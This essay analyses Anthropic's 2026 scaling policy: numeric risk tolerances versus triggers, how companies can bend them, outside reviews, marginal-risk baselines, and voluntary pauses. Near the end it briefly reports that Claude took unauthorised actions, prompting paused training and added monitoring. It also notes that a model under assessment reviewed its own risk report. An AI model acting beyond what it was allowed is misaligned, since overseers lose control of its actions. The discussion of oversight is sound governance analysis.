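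In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had drawn on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

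In both cases, METR relied partly on evidence from after the model's release. A company does not have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model, which is when a trigger or a tolerance is supposed to apply.

### How each rule bends

A numeric tolerance gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates, and it can do so without making any single assumption look unreasonable. If the estimate is the product of five quantities and the company lowers each by 30%, the result falls to about a sixth of its original value. An estimate of 1 in 2,000 becomes about 1 in 12,000, which would satisfy a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

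A company that uses a trigger is tempted to find that its model has not reached it, especially when the safeguards that would follow are demanding. Karnofsky wrote that the demanding requirements attached to Anthropic's higher triggers had harmed the company's risk assessment. Staff would have had to keep arguing either that models were below the triggers or that the safeguards were good enough, because the alternative was a pause that he thought would be bad for the company and the world. His account is first-hand, but he was defending his own rewrite.

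It is unclear which rule a company would find harder to bend. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test more easily than they can check a risk estimate's assumption about how many terrorists there are. But a finding that a model does not provide "significant" help may rest on a judgement that nobody wrote down.

A company can also change the rule. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of the company's directors. But Anthropic does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect.

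Karnofsky's solution was to stop automatically requiring a pause when a Risk Report finds high risk, which he expects will make it easier for Anthropic to be honest in these reports. The change also makes an honest finding less consequential. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm governments and the public as much as a pause would.

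A company can also give each step to different people, so that whoever chooses the limit does not also estimate the risk or decide on the release. Anthropic's policy does this only partly. Its specialists draft the Risk Report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The same two people propose changes to the policy. For the August report, Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to write a review. If the model were misaligned, its favourable opinion would be very weak evidence.

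Outside reviewers have less to gain from a release. Anthropic's policy says they should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI developers for income. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. However, it must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a model at the automated-research trigger and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Karnofsky explained that such reviews were still experimental and that Anthropic wanted to be sure it could find suitable reviewers before committing to more. The Trust can request a review at any time, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it did not request one for the August report.

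The terms of a review also affect how much it can reveal. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. By November, METR had gained much wider access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

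Regulators could go further and make their own estimates, which Koessler and colleagues thought might be necessary if regulators set the tolerances. A regulator earns nothing from a release and can apply the same assumptions to every company. But it would need the companies' confidential data and enough specialists to interpret it. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether those arguments are adequate.

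### When every company passes

Anthropic's policy also lets the company defend a decision by citing marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects hardly anyone and deprives legitimate users of its benefits.

A limit on how much each model may add to existing risk works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose AI already creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and each company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. If five companies each release two models a year and every model just passes, the yearly risk rises to about 2.6 in 1,000 after one year, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

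| Time | Models released | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After one year | 10 | 1 in 390 |
| After two years | 20 | 1 in 150 |
| After three years | 30 | 1 in 57 |

Each release raises the baseline for the next, so the risk is more than 17 times higher even though no company has broken the rule. If the companies had measured against the original risk, the first model would have used up the whole allowance and the second would have failed.

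Equally capable models create a similar problem even without growth. If attackers can choose among five such models, withdrawing one makes almost no difference. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, although the five models together create all of the danger.

The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose inconsistently. Anthropic's policy contains both a fixed baseline and a moving one. Its trigger for novel weapons suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Its definition of marginal risk refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which rise as competitors release better models.

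Anthropic has added some protections against misuse of the argument. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument. These steps would make the growth in the table visible, but they would not stop it. A limit on the industry's total risk could. If the limit were 2 in 1,000, the eighth release would exceed it, and someone with authority over all five companies would have to refuse that release.

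### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood Anthropic's old policy as a firm promise to pause. Some critics said that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen careers partly on that basis. These critics had expected Anthropic to adjust the details as it learned more, but not to remove the central promise. They argued that such a promise means little if the company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

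Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wished the first version had sounded less like a unilateral commitment. He still thought a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but did not trust himself to define them in advance. He expected that if Anthropic paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would simply look alarmist and its rivals would benefit.

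Critics also objected that this argument sorts companies into careful and careless ones, when a company's carefulness depends on what it does. If Anthropic matches the pace of its least careful rival to keep its influence, it weakens its claim to be a careful company whose influence is worth keeping.

Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive. They think the old promise made Anthropic less likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publicly breaking the promise would have been embarrassing. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. They value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering internal models, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also think it could have made more unconditional promises without giving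 up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

Their worry about other companies is harder to dismiss. Eleven others had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and could now cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped others would copy the new policy, but accepted that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing. OpenAI's later conduct is somewhat reassuring, because it paused development of Astra in August when the model approached a trigger.

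### Holding back without a rule

Anthropic has also slowed down several times since it dropped its promise. After Claude took unauthorised actions, the company paused some training environments while it added monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November, Amodei disclosed a pause in general releases of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

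Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

These decisions show that a leading company can hold back alone for weeks without giving up the race, but they are weaker evidence about the multi-year pause that Karnofsky feared. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His critics want more than voluntary delays. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement about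 the company's risk-taking, released the day before its stock market debut.

Amodei now wants legislation to pace the whole industry, which would spare a careful company from stopping alone. As a first step, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. An auditor could check this rule from the company's records, without testing novices or estimating how many attackers there are. But the wait is the same length however dangerous the model turns out to be.
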